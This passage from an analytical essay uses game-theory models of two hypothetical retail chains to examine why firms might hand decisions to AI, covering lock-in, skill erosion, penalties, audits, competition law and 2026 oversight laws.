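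Layoffs don't show which decisions a company has delegated. The employees who remain might approve everything the AI does, or very little of it. A company that had hired too many people could also give AI as the reason. But if Dorsey's explanation is right, it fits a plain preference for delegation quite well, because a company that can do the same work with far fewer people has a reason to cut jobs even if no rival does.

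His wish to act before being forced also suggests some fear of rivals, and his forecast could spread that fear. In the stag hunt between Alder and Birch, Alder keeps human control only if it thinks the chance that Birch will do the same is above two-thirds. A manager at Alder who believed that most companies were about to delegate would put that chance below half, and so would delegate. If enough managers reasoned this way, the forecast would come true, even if all of them would have kept control had the others done so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the forecast would not change Alder's decision, because Alder would delegate whatever it expected Birch to do.

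A chief executive who says that competition left no choice may be sincere, but the claim is also convenient. It lets the executive blame the market for layoffs and assure investors that management is keeping up. Even if the claim is true, it is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. An admission that could hurt the speaker is better evidence. Siemiatkowski had little to gain by saying that Klarna's cost-cutting had made its service worse.

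Walther, a commentator, makes a similar claim with less at stake. She writes that firms which don't make the most of AI risk losing to those that do. She calls this a collective action problem because each firm acts sensibly, but all end up with unsustainable expectations of their workers. She offers no evidence from firms that tried to hold back. Her advice also fits poorly with her diagnosis. She recommends that managers limit how much extra work they demand after introducing AI, and says that companies which do this perform better in the long run. If that is true, a sensible firm would hold back whatever its rivals did, and there would be no collective action problem.

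Surveys of executives can run into the same difficulty. Suppose 80 per cent of retail executives agree that a firm without AI will fall behind. Some may be thinking of AI that only gives advice. Others may mean that they would delegate whatever their rivals do, or only because their rivals are delegating. A better question would specify the decision and what rivals will do: "If your three closest competitors were certain to keep people approving prices for the next three years, would you do the same?"

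Finding more AI in more competitive industries would also be hard to interpret. Firms in crowded markets often have thin profit margins, which give them a reason to save money whatever technology their rivals use. Large firms may adopt technology early because they can afford it, even if they face less pressure. In the disk-drive industry, large manufacturers led the technology race, but competition strengthened them less than it strengthened small ones.

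### Choices made when rivals hold back

Two facts about a firm that has delegated would largely show which game it is in. The first is whether it would have delegated if its rivals had been certain to keep control. The second is whether it would prefer all firms to keep control or all firms to delegate.

| Would delegate even if rivals kept control? | Prefers that everyone keeps control? | What this suggests |
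|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Yes | No | Plain preference for delegation |
| No | No | Firms that want to delegate together, as in some of the paint examples |

Most of the evidence so far comes from markets where rivals had already moved or were about to, so it can't fill in the first column. The speed traders' opposition to delays can't fill in the second, because those delays would have ended both the race for speed and the profits from winning it.

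An event that restricts AI use at only some firms could help show whether rivals' moves drive delegation. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites research that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study how AI affects the use of financial information. A similar study could look at firms outside Italy whose main competitors were Italian. If these firms used AI as much during the ban as before it, their choice probably didn't depend on their rivals' use. But the ban was short and mainly affected a chatbot that gives advice, so a test of delegation would need a longer restriction on systems that act.

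A union contract might provide one. Suppose Birch signs a public agreement that, for the next three years, a manager will approve every employee's schedule. Researchers could then compare Alder with similar chains whose rivals have made no such promise. They would need chains that had not yet delegated, because one that had already dismissed its schedulers might be unable to respond. They would also need to check that Alder's own staff weren't demanding the same contract.

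If 60 per cent of the chains with unrestricted rivals handed over their scheduling in those three years, and 58 per cent of the chains with restricted rivals did too, few chains could have been in a stag hunt. If only 20 per cent of the chains with restricted rivals did, many of the chains with unrestricted rivals probably delegated because they expected others to. Researchers could then ask the chains that delegated despite having restricted rivals whether they would sign a binding agreement to keep people in charge if every competitor had to sign it too. Chains in a prisoner's dilemma would want to sign, while those that simply preferred delegation would refuse.

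## Whether a firm can take decisions back

A chain that has dismissed its schedulers may have to go on delegating even if all its rivals promise to keep people in charge. This is lock-in, where going back to human decisions has become too costly or impossible. The risk of lock-in affects which game firms are playing, because a firm risks less by trying something it can easily undo.

### How lock-in changes the game

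If Alder can easily undo delegation, it can let AI set its prices for six months and go back if it doesn't like the results. It can also respond to Birch without giving up control permanently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each chain kept people in charge because otherwise the other would delegate too. That threat still works when delegation is permanent, since Alder only has to delegate to carry it out, but the chains can't return to both keeping people in charge afterwards.

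Suppose Alder mistakes an ordinary sale at Birch for AI pricing and delegates in response, and Birch follows. If both take the decision back after a year, each loses 3. If neither can, each loses 3 every year, for an average total of 7.5 if there is a 60 per cent chance of another year after each one.

Losing skills can also change what firms want. Suppose that after several years of delegation, setting prices by hand would cost each chain 4 a year in mistakes because its staff are out of practice. If both chains went back to it, each would get −4 instead of the original 0, which is worse than the −3 each gets when both delegate. Both would now reject an agreement to set prices by hand that they would gladly have signed at the start, and a researcher who asked them now would conclude that they simply preferred delegation.

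The loss need not be permanent. If staff regained their skills after two years, going back would cost each chain 8 in total, while delegation would cost it 3 every year. A manager who looks two years ahead would stay with AI, because staying would cost 6 rather than 8, but one who looks five years ahead would go back, because staying would cost 15.

### Skills that fade unnoticed

One firm found out how much skill it had lost only after it switched off its software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and equipment. As the accountants came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its output less carefully and did less to maintain their own competence. According to iTnews' *AI and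 skillsets*, they could not do the task once the firm stopped using the software, and this caused major problems for clients. Workers and managers can both fail to notice such a loss until the system is gone, which an earlier paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues calls latent deskilling.

The case is good evidence that a firm can misjudge whether it could go back to doing the work itself, although it concerns one firm and a narrow task. It doesn't show that the firm regretted automating. Stuff reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on his team's complacency. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. The danger comes when workers lose skills in tasks they are still responsible for.

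Studies of doctors have had mixed results. Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations they did without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

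A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, however, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

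Doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves while the AI pointed things out, but an Alder buyer who hasn't set a price for five years would be more like the accountants.

A firm can take steps to maintain its workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers step in when AI fails. In the model, involving them in the work lowers output now but preserves their skill. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs their skill less often, but they also get less practice. An article on the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, just as pilots have to do some flying without autopilot.

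Alder could keep its buyers in practice cheaply. If they set 1,000 prices a week by hand, at three minutes each and £20 an hour, the practice would cost £52,000 a year, or about 0.05 per cent of sales. Continuing the practice may be harder, because cancelling it has no visible effect and Birch can hire the buyers Alder has paid to train.

#### Forgetting and relearning

How hard it is to go back to working without AI may depend more on how fast people relearn skills than on how fast they forget them. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models people who work either alone or with AI and tend to copy others who do better. Practice raises a person's skill towards 1, and reliance on AI lets it fall towards 0. Work done alone has a value equal to the person's skill, while work done with AI has a value of *b* regardless of skill.

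A population of experts starts to adopt AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI does better than an expert. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, anyone who gives it up does poor work at first, so few people want to copy them. With the paper's default values, independent work spreads again only if *b* falls below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population keeps working the way it already does, so a period of low prices that lifts *b* above 1 can leave people dependent on AI long after prices have gone back up. If people relearned twice as fast, the 0.32 threshold would rise to 0.49, but how fast they forget doesn't affect it.

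The people in Lambiotte's model copy successful colleagues without foreseeing how badly they will do at first when they go back to working without AI. A firm can foresee this and pay for a year of retraining, so it should find going back easier, provided that somebody can still teach the work. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds that skill loss can lock people into AI, and that more varied AI output can make this harder to reverse, probably because people gain less by standing out from AI users whose work is already varied. Both papers are theoretical and concern individuals, so we can't use their thresholds to estimate how far AI's value to a retailer would have to fall before it took decisions back.

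### What else a firm dismantles

Other routes to lock-in are plausible but hard to measure. Practice can't maintain the skills of people who have left, and dismissed managers take unrecorded knowledge with them. Alder's old paint buyer might have known that one supplier always delivered a week later than promised. The order history shows that she ordered early but not why. If the AI has learned the pattern from the data, Alder loses little as long as it keeps the AI, but a new buyer would have to rediscover that the supplier delivers late.

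Alder may also rebuild its work around the pricing system's speed. If the system changes each of 20,000 prices ten times a day, it makes 1.4 million changes a week. At a minute each, setting them by hand would take more than 580 full-time staff. Alder could go back to weekly prices, which would need only eight or nine people, but by then its deliveries and staff rotas might depend on the system's hourly forecasts, and it would have to change those too.

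Alder also can't easily return to human ordering on its own if its trading partners have come to expect instant replies. This kind of lock-in should vary a great deal between industries. High-speed share traders could hardly go back at all, but most hardware suppliers could presumably wait until the afternoon for a reply.

The company that sells Alder its AI may gain if going back to a human team is expensive. Suppose the system saves Alder £500,000 a year compared with a human team, and rebuilding that team would cost £1 million. Before Alder dismisses its team, the supplier can raise its annual fee by at most £500,000 without losing Alder as a customer. Afterwards, if Alder spreads the cost of rebuilding over five years, the supplier can raise the fee by almost £700,000. Alder would then be nearly £200,000 a year worse off than if it had never delegated, but would still have no financial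 reason to go back to a human team. Competition between suppliers would limit such increases, as long as Alder can easily move its data and connect another system.

### When AI does strategy and profits are good

Firms may also leave decisions with AI because they are making money. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, published in *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm lets an AI system choose its business model, meaning its activities and the resources behind them. Each system has an enormous but finite list of business models and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In every period, it picks the business model that it predicts will earn the most over a fixed number of periods, then gives more weight to the theories that best predicted the result.

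A system gets results only for the choices it has made. Its forecasts for those choices become almost perfect, but its forecasts for other choices can stay wrong forever, because it has no reason to try a business model that it predicts will do worse. The paper proves that the industry eventually settles into such a state, called a self-confirming equilibrium. An outsider might not notice that firms had stopped trying new business models, because they may still launch new products and run research programmes.

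In the paper's example, two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units. Leaving out random noise in the price, a firm's profits are:

| | Rival makes 22.5 units | Rival makes 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes 22.5 units | 1,013 | 844 |
| Firm makes 30 units | 1,125 | 900 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and 900 each is the normal competitive result. But both systems initially estimate that making 22.5 units will earn 837 and making 30 will earn only 778. Both therefore make 22.5, and because the resulting high price matches their estimates, they keep making 22.5. The firms escape the competitive result because neither system learns that it could have earned 1,125 by producing more.

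Each firm earns an eighth more than under normal competition, while customers pay 55 a unit instead of 40. Delegation can therefore benefit every firm, unlike a race that destroys the industry's profits, and the owners have little reason to want their decisions back. But these profits depend on the paper's illustrative starting beliefs. If both systems had expected to earn the most by making 30 units, they could have settled there and earned 900 each. The proof shows that forecasts become accurate, but profits can still be high or low.

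A manager could disturb this state by adding a business model that wasn't on her system's list. In the paper, she does so only if

ηδ^d(2ω − 1)*s*/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δ^d)V.

Here η is the chance that her search succeeds, *s* is the yearly saving if it does, and δ is the value today of £1 received a year from now. The market takes *d* years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to high prices. K is the cost of searching, φ is the cost of the disruption, and V is the value of leaving things alone.

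Suppose Alder's manager has a 50 per cent chance of finding a way to save £400,000 a year. Let δ be 0.9, *d* be 2 and ω be 80 per cent, and suppose K and φ add up to £100,000. The left side is then about £970,000. If leaving things alone is worth £5 million, the right side is £575,000 and she goes ahead. If it is worth £10 million, the right side is £1.05 million and she doesn't. She therefore has less reason to interfere when the AI has done better for the firm.

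The formula probably overstates her reluctance, because it assumes Alder would lose all its usual profits while the market settled. If it kept half of them, she would go ahead in both cases. The proof also requires that each system starts with at least one correct theory and that the market's underlying rules never change. A more doubtful assumption is that only people can notice the list is incomplete. The paper's evidence for this comes mostly from research published before 2025, on much weaker systems. If an AI system could extend its own list, it might still leave a profitable arrangement alone for the same reason as the manager. According to the paper, new entrants, who have no such profits to protect, would probably do more of the disrupting.

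### When fewer people check

Delegation can also weaken the standards that firms rely on one another to keep. In the delegation-verification dilemma, Hila writes the usefulness of delegating as P(*n*)/C + *rn*, where *n* is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit of working the same way as others. Beyond some point, quality falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

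This could lock people in. Suppose *n* is a share of all users, C is 1 and *r* is 0.3, and quality drops from 0.9 to 0.7 as the share who delegate rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The usefulness of delegating still rises from 0.93 to 0.97, so people have slightly more reason to delegate even though the work has got worse.

Something similar could happen to the product descriptions on Alder's website. If paint makers and rival shops all stopped checking theirs, Alder would have to check more to keep its own accurate, and shoppers who had found errors elsewhere might not trust Alder's either. Hila's argument doesn't imply that everyone ends up delegating. A lasting minority may still check because they care about reliability, or organisations may require people to show where their information came from. Even delegation lock-in can break down if enough undetected errors build up.

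### Why firms might go back

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* includes a result called the "irreversibility of automation", but the result is weaker than its name suggests. In the paper's model, once AI becomes the cheaper choice for a task, the firm never gives the task back to a person, as long as the AI's cost never rises and neither the person's cost nor the firm's constraints change. The result also assumes that switching costs are negligible, so the firm isn't locked in and keeps the AI because it is cheaper. According to the paper, better-trained people, riskier AI or new regulation could each reverse the decision.

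Suppose AI pricing costs Alder £100 per 1,000 prices plus £400 in expected losses, while a person would cost £600 in total. If a lawsuit raised the expected losses to £550, the person would be cheaper. But if rehiring and retraining added £80 per 1,000 prices, Alder would keep the AI. This lock-in makes a firm slower to respond to bad news, but it can still bring people back if the news is bad enough.

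Some failures are more likely than others to have this effect. Customers notice bad service, as Klarna's did, but a pricing system that is slightly wrong every day may never cause a crisis. Liability could be a stronger reason. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* says that an AI system can't bear legal liability, so using one is riskier where somebody has to answer for the decision. European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and the World Economic Forum article notes that a token human review doesn't satisfy it. This might lead a lender or an employer to bring people back, but it is unlikely to change how a firm prices paint.

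Alder's cost of rehiring buyers depends partly on whether its rivals still employ them. If Birch does, Alder can hire two of Birch's buyers and have them train others. If every chain dismissed its buyers ten years ago, many will have retired or forgotten the work. One chain's delegation is therefore easier to reverse than a whole industry's. By keeping people in charge, Birch preserves skills that Alder can hire later without having paid to maintain them.

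### What it is worth to wait

A firm that can't undo a move has a reason to learn more before making it. Suppose delegation is equally likely to gain Alder £300,000 a year or lose it £200,000 a year over the next ten years. A year's trial in one shop would show which. For simplicity, assume the trial is free and money keeps its value.

| | Delegate everywhere now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
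| Alder can't go back | £500,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Alder can go back for free | £1,400,000 | £1,350,000 |

If Alder delegates now and can't go back, it gains an average of £50,000 a year, or £500,000 over ten years. If it waits a year, it gives up the first year's gain but delegates only if the trial goes well, so it has an even chance of nine good years. Waiting is therefore worth £850,000 more on average. If going back is free, delegating at once is slightly better, because Alder can stop after a year if things go badly.

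Competition can make firms give up the value of waiting. Suppose neither chain can reverse its decision to delegate, and that if only one delegates now, it takes customers worth £1 million from the other over the ten years. Alder then does better by delegating now, whatever Birch does. It gets £1.5 million instead of £1.35 million if Birch waits, and £500,000 instead of £350,000 if Birch delegates now. Birch faces the same choice, so the chains are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both delegate now and get £500,000 each, although they could have had £1.35 million each if both had waited. If half of the customers who left the slower chain went to online shops instead of its rival, delegating first would bring in only £1 million. The chains would then be in a stag hunt, in which each does better by waiting if the other also waits.

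If the same two chains could take decisions back for free, they would have no dilemma, because delegating now would give each of them £1.4 million, more than if both had waited. But in the version where the rival wins all the customers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma if going back costs each of them even slightly more than £100,000.

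## Whether firms could agree, or be made, to keep people in charge

If Alder and Birch would both be better off holding back from delegation, they could try to agree to do so, or a government could require it. In a stag hunt, each chain would keep the agreement if it had good reason to believe the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would break its promise unless doing so left it worse off. If the chains prefer delegation, neither wants an agreement, and someone else would have to press them to keep people in charge.

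### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, each chain gains 2 by delegating, whatever the other does. Suppose a law makes any chain that delegates pay 3. Alder's payoffs are then:

| | Birch keeps | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps | 0 | −5 |
| Alder delegates, no penalty | 2 | −3 |
| Alder delegates, penalty of 3 | −1 | −6 |

With the penalty, keeping human control is the better reply in both columns. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both firms keep control, pay no penalty, and get 0 instead of −3.

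Any penalty above 2 would have this effect if the chains were sure to pay it. If inspectors caught only one delegating chain in four, the fine would have to be above 8. The penalty could also come from a contract under which a chain that delegates pays the other 3. If both delegated, the payments would cancel out and each would still get −3. If only one kept control, it would get −5 + 3 = −2, which is better than delegating too. This would work only if a court would enforce the contract.

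A penalty may only have to outweigh a modest gain. BIAC's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which most companies that reported savings from using AI in some part of their business put them at under 10 per cent. AI has improved a great deal since then. But those savings include what a firm could gain while people still approved every decision, so the gain from delegation alone was probably smaller.

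In the stag hunt, a chain that delegates alone already loses 1, so a much smaller penalty can be enough. Without a penalty, Alder keeps control only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A penalty of *f* lowers that threshold to (2 − *f*)/3. With a penalty of 0.6, the threshold is just under half, so two chains that have no idea what the other will do, and treat the odds as even, would both keep people in charge.

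Firms that prefer delegation are harder to dissuade. When shoppers, staff and the public bear most of the harm, each chain gains 5 by delegating, so a penalty of 3 does not change its choice. Suppose courts make each delegating chain pay for all the harm it does to outsiders, which is 4. A chain that delegates alone then gets 1, one that keeps control alone gets −4, and each gets −3 if both delegate. Both still delegate because they pay for the harm but not for the customers they take from each other. The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* has the same gap. However, the chains are now in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would welcome a rule that stopped both from delegating.

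Making firms liable for what their AI agents do may require new law. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for events they could neither foresee nor control. If courts applied that limit to AI agents, a firm might pay less for harm done by a system it no longer understood, and so would have a reason to give up oversight. One remedy they discuss is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. Another is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. A firm could then limit its losses by giving its agent very little money, so registration looks like the safer way to hold firms liable.

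### Giving rivals a reason to believe each other

Alder might publish a list of the decisions that take effect without human approval, and pay an outside auditor to check it. A certificate that a manager approves every price would be of little use, since she might be approving one every 14 seconds. The auditor should find out how many prices each reviewer handles and how often she changes one. He could also plant some wrong prices to see whether she catches them, much as Yin and colleagues suggest to keep reviewers attentive.

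An industry standard could set the same tests for every chain, so that Alder would not have to judge Birch's arrangements for itself.

Insurance could also help, because an insurer with many clients may learn about failures that no single chain has experienced and set its premiums accordingly. If Alder's managers put the risk cost at 2 when it is 3, they keep control only if they are certain that Birch will. A quote that corrected their estimate would lower the required probability to two-thirds. But the insurer would charge only for losses that Alder would otherwise bear, so the premium would leave out much of the harm to shoppers. An accurate premium also would not end a prisoner's dilemma between managers who already knew the risk.

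With many firms, a pledge can remove the danger of going first. Suppose 31 chains are in a stag hunt with a tipping point of one third, and a pledge to keep people in charge takes effect only once 22 have signed. Each signatory then knows that at most nine of its 30 rivals will delegate, which is below the tipping point, so it does better to keep control. The nine chains that haven't signed would also do better to keep control. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, every signatory would do better to break the pledge.

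Companies that sell AI have a reason to encourage the opposite belief. In a report quoted by BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, Google Cloud tells companies that their competitors will use AI agents, whatever their industry. That may well be true, but in a stag hunt such a forecast, like Dorsey's, can be self-fulfilling. Firms that would all have preferred to go without agents could buy them because they expect their competitors to.

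### Catching a rival that has delegated

Firms that compete year after year can punish each other without going to court. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 60 per cent chance of another year, each chain does better to keep people in charge if its rival would notice a switch to AI within a year and respond by handing its own decisions to AI for good.

If Birch takes two years to notice, that threat is too weak to deter Alder. Alder gains 2 a year for an average of 1.6 years, or 3.2, and then loses 3 a year for an average of 0.9 years, or 2.7, so cheating leaves it 0.5 ahead. With this delay, the threat would deter Alder only if the chance of another year were above 63 per cent. If Birch instead discovers cheating by chance, it needs at least a 44 per cent chance of finding out each year to deter Alder.

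That could be difficult, because Birch can see only the results of Alder's decisions, not who makes them. If Alder's prices change every ten minutes through the night, software is probably setting them alone, but prices that change every Monday could come from software or from a meeting. Birch might notice that it was losing customers but blame a good buyer at Alder or a new car park. It would find it even harder to tell whether Alder had delegated hiring or negotiations with suppliers. Birch could look for clues in job advertisements or ask people who used to work at Alder, but it still wouldn't learn whether the remaining managers read what they approve.

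Poor information also leads to false alarms, which are a reason to limit how long the punishment lasts. If Birch delegated for one year and then went back, Alder would expect to lose 1.8, less than the 2 it gained by cheating. With two years of retaliation, Alder would expect to lose about 2.9, enough to deter it. After a false alarm, the chains could return to human control instead of both delegating forever. But a two-year punishment is possible only if delegation is reversible.

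Hadfield and Koh discuss how records of past behaviour can sustain cooperation, because future partners can refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated. They cite a theoretical result by Pei that cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records. Alder's own log of approvals would therefore reassure Birch less than a log that an outsider kept and Alder couldn't edit.

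Software might even bind firms that don't trust each other. Hadfield and Koh describe research on AI agents that can read each other's source code. Suppose each chain writes a program that chooses Keep if the other chain's program is identical and Delegate otherwise. If Alder rewrote its program to delegate, Birch's would delegate too, and Alder would get −3 instead of 0. Both chains can therefore keep control even if they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. But it is hard to connect the program to what happens in the office. It could lock the pricing system until a manager entered a decision, but it couldn't make her think about it first.

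### When the agreement is illegal

An agreement between Alder and Birch to keep people in charge of prices could break competition law. The European Union's treaties ban agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the agreement.

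Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have helped the public, the two chains might be holding back one that harms it. European law allows some restrictive agreements if the firms can prove that the agreements bring improvements and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. American courts may be less receptive. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress.

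Regulators would have good reason to be suspicious of such an agreement. In the Christmas tree example, an agreement not to hire aggressive managers would cost customers more than the two chains gained. But in the paint example, keeping the owners in charge of prices helps customers. A regulator would therefore have to work out how delegation affects prices in the particular market, rather than rely on what the firms say about human control.

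Some approaches are legally safer than others. Alder can commit itself to human oversight without consulting Birch. An industry body could publish a voluntary standard open to every firm, with auditors who report whether a chain meets it and disclose nothing about prices. Keeping price data out matters because, according to the law firm Davis Polk, an important question in American cases on pricing algorithms has been whether the software used competitors' information. American law also generally protects firms that lobby together for legislation, so Alder and Birch could jointly ask for a rule that they could not legally agree on in private.

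So far, business groups have mostly lobbied against limits on AI adoption. BIAC argues that regulators should not hold back early adopters of AI to let other firms catch up, and that competition law is the wrong tool for limiting disruption to jobs. If many firms were delegating decisions to AI against their will, one might expect some to ask for binding limits. The lobbying therefore suggests that firms prefer to delegate, but the evidence is weak because a federation speaks for businesses with very different interests and may oppose regulation out of habit.

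### What the law requires in late 2026

Company law usually requires a person in charge but leaves open what that person decides. In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director, and in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, all directors must be human. Directors can hand most decisions to employees or software. British directors must also use independent judgement and reasonable care, so a board that approved everything its AI system proposed might be breaking the law. But courts rarely examine a board's work until something has gone wrong, and these rules don't stop Alder's directors from letting software set every price.

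#### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much more than a signature, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be helped to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The Act separately requires firms to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

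These duties protect human oversight without requiring firms to play Keep. A system can act without waiting for approval, as long as people can follow what it does and intervene. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most such cases, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Alder's prices and stock orders fall outside the high-risk list as INNOQ summarises it, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. But the list would cover some of Alder's decisions about staff. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the employment category includes filtering CVs, promoting or dismissing people, and allocating tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the European Commission's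 draft guidelines, a system whose output heavily influences the result may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason. Private firms' systems already on the market or in use by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

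This exemption could encourage firms to delegate early. A chain that starts using hiring software in November 2027 may be able to keep using it without taking on these duties, while a rival that buys a newly released system in January 2028 has to comply. Frequent updates might limit the advantage, since a large enough change would bring the older system under the rules.

Once the duties apply, fines can reach 3 per cent of a mid-sized firm's worldwide turnover. Suppose overseeing hiring cost such a firm 0.34 per cent of sales a year, which is what reviewing every price cost Alder. Complying would save the firm money if it otherwise expected to pay the maximum fine more than about once every nine years. Even fairly infrequent inspections could therefore make compliance the firm's best choice, as long as oversight is cheap.

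#### American rules on decisions about people

Colorado defines human review strictly but requires it only in limited circumstances. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must have training, look at the available evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output. The law covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, health care, education and essential government services. It excludes routine scheduling and doesn't cover decisions such as how to price paint.

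A person can ask for this review only after a decision has gone against them, and the firm has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Competition could weaken this requirement. If Birch rejects job applicants in seconds and almost never reconsiders, Alder may argue that paying people to reconsider its own rejections is no longer commercially reasonable. Courts might reject that argument, but the wording allows it. If they accepted it, a rule meant to relieve competitive pressure on firms would require less of them as that pressure grew.

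The law replaced a broader one from 2024 that never took effect. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement, and asks for at least a year's delay after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). A firm in a prisoner's dilemma responds to the penalty it expects to pay, and it may expect none if it doesn't consider its own violations egregious.

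California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls their thresholds vastly different. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Having a person sign off on decisions does not exempt a firm unless that person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision.

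#### American rules on pricing

State laws on pricing software don't require a person to approve prices, and they apply even when one does. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that they depend mainly on what data the software uses. Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Connecticut bans software that uses landlords' private data to advise on rents. Maryland bans large food shops from using a customer's personal data to charge that customer more for most groceries.

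A New Jersey law signed in July 2026 may do more for human control, although it doesn't mention it. For a year from February 2027, shops there can't install new electronic shelf labels, except to repair or replace existing ones. The law will also limit certain cost-based price differences on groceries to one change every 24 hours. Slower price changes remove part of the advantage of delegation, because a manager has time to check a price that can change only once a day. Rivals and inspectors can also see how often a price changes much more easily than they can find out whether anyone thought about it.

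| Law | Does it cover Alder's paint prices? | What must a person do? |
|---|---|---|
| British and Delaware company law | Only through directors' general duties | Serve as a director, with power to delegate |
| EU AI Act | No | Be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | No | Review a decision properly if the affected person asks and it is commercially reasonable |
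| California's rules on automated decisions | No | Nothing in every case, but real human involvement can take a firm outside the rules |
| State laws on pricing software | In some cases | Nothing |

The writer Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that oversight laws can work for long. He expects people to act as "sock puppets" for AI systems, and reviewers to keep quiet if they know less than the system and could lose their jobs for slowing it down. The European and Colorado laws address part of this problem by requiring that reviewers have training and the authority to overrule the system. But a firm can grant that authority and then promote the reviewers who seldom use it. Inspectors would need to test whether reviewers catch errors, and even that becomes difficult once the system is much better at the work than the reviewers are.

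### AI advisers for owners and voters

Some AI researchers think owners would keep control without much coordination. Shareholders can replace a company's board, and they could ask AI advisers where a new way of running the company would lead. They would reject the change out of self-interest if honest advisers warned that it would leave them powerless. On this view, AI can make a company's decisions as long as people still decide how to spend the profits. If a few companies escaped their owners' control anyway, courts and voters could deal with them.

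Critics reply that a company that waits for people to consider advice will lose to one that doesn't, since people may take days over a meeting that AI systems could simulate in seconds. They also expect checking whether an AI system is trustworthy to remain expensive, so that careful owners fall further behind every year. The optimists expect owners to pay for most of this checking once and then have systems that serve them faithfully at full speed. Like the disagreement between Critch and Christiano, this one depends on a cost that neither side has measured.

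Even if the advisers were honest and cheap, what they could achieve would depend on the game. In a stag hunt they could do a great deal, because Alder's and Birch's advisers could examine evidence of each other's plans and quickly confirm that both chains meant to keep people in charge. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each adviser would have to recommend delegation, but it could also tell its chain's owners that a law with a penalty of 3 would leave them 3 better off. Both sets of owners would then have reason to support the law, which is roughly what the optimists predict. The law would have to pass before delegation became too costly to reverse.

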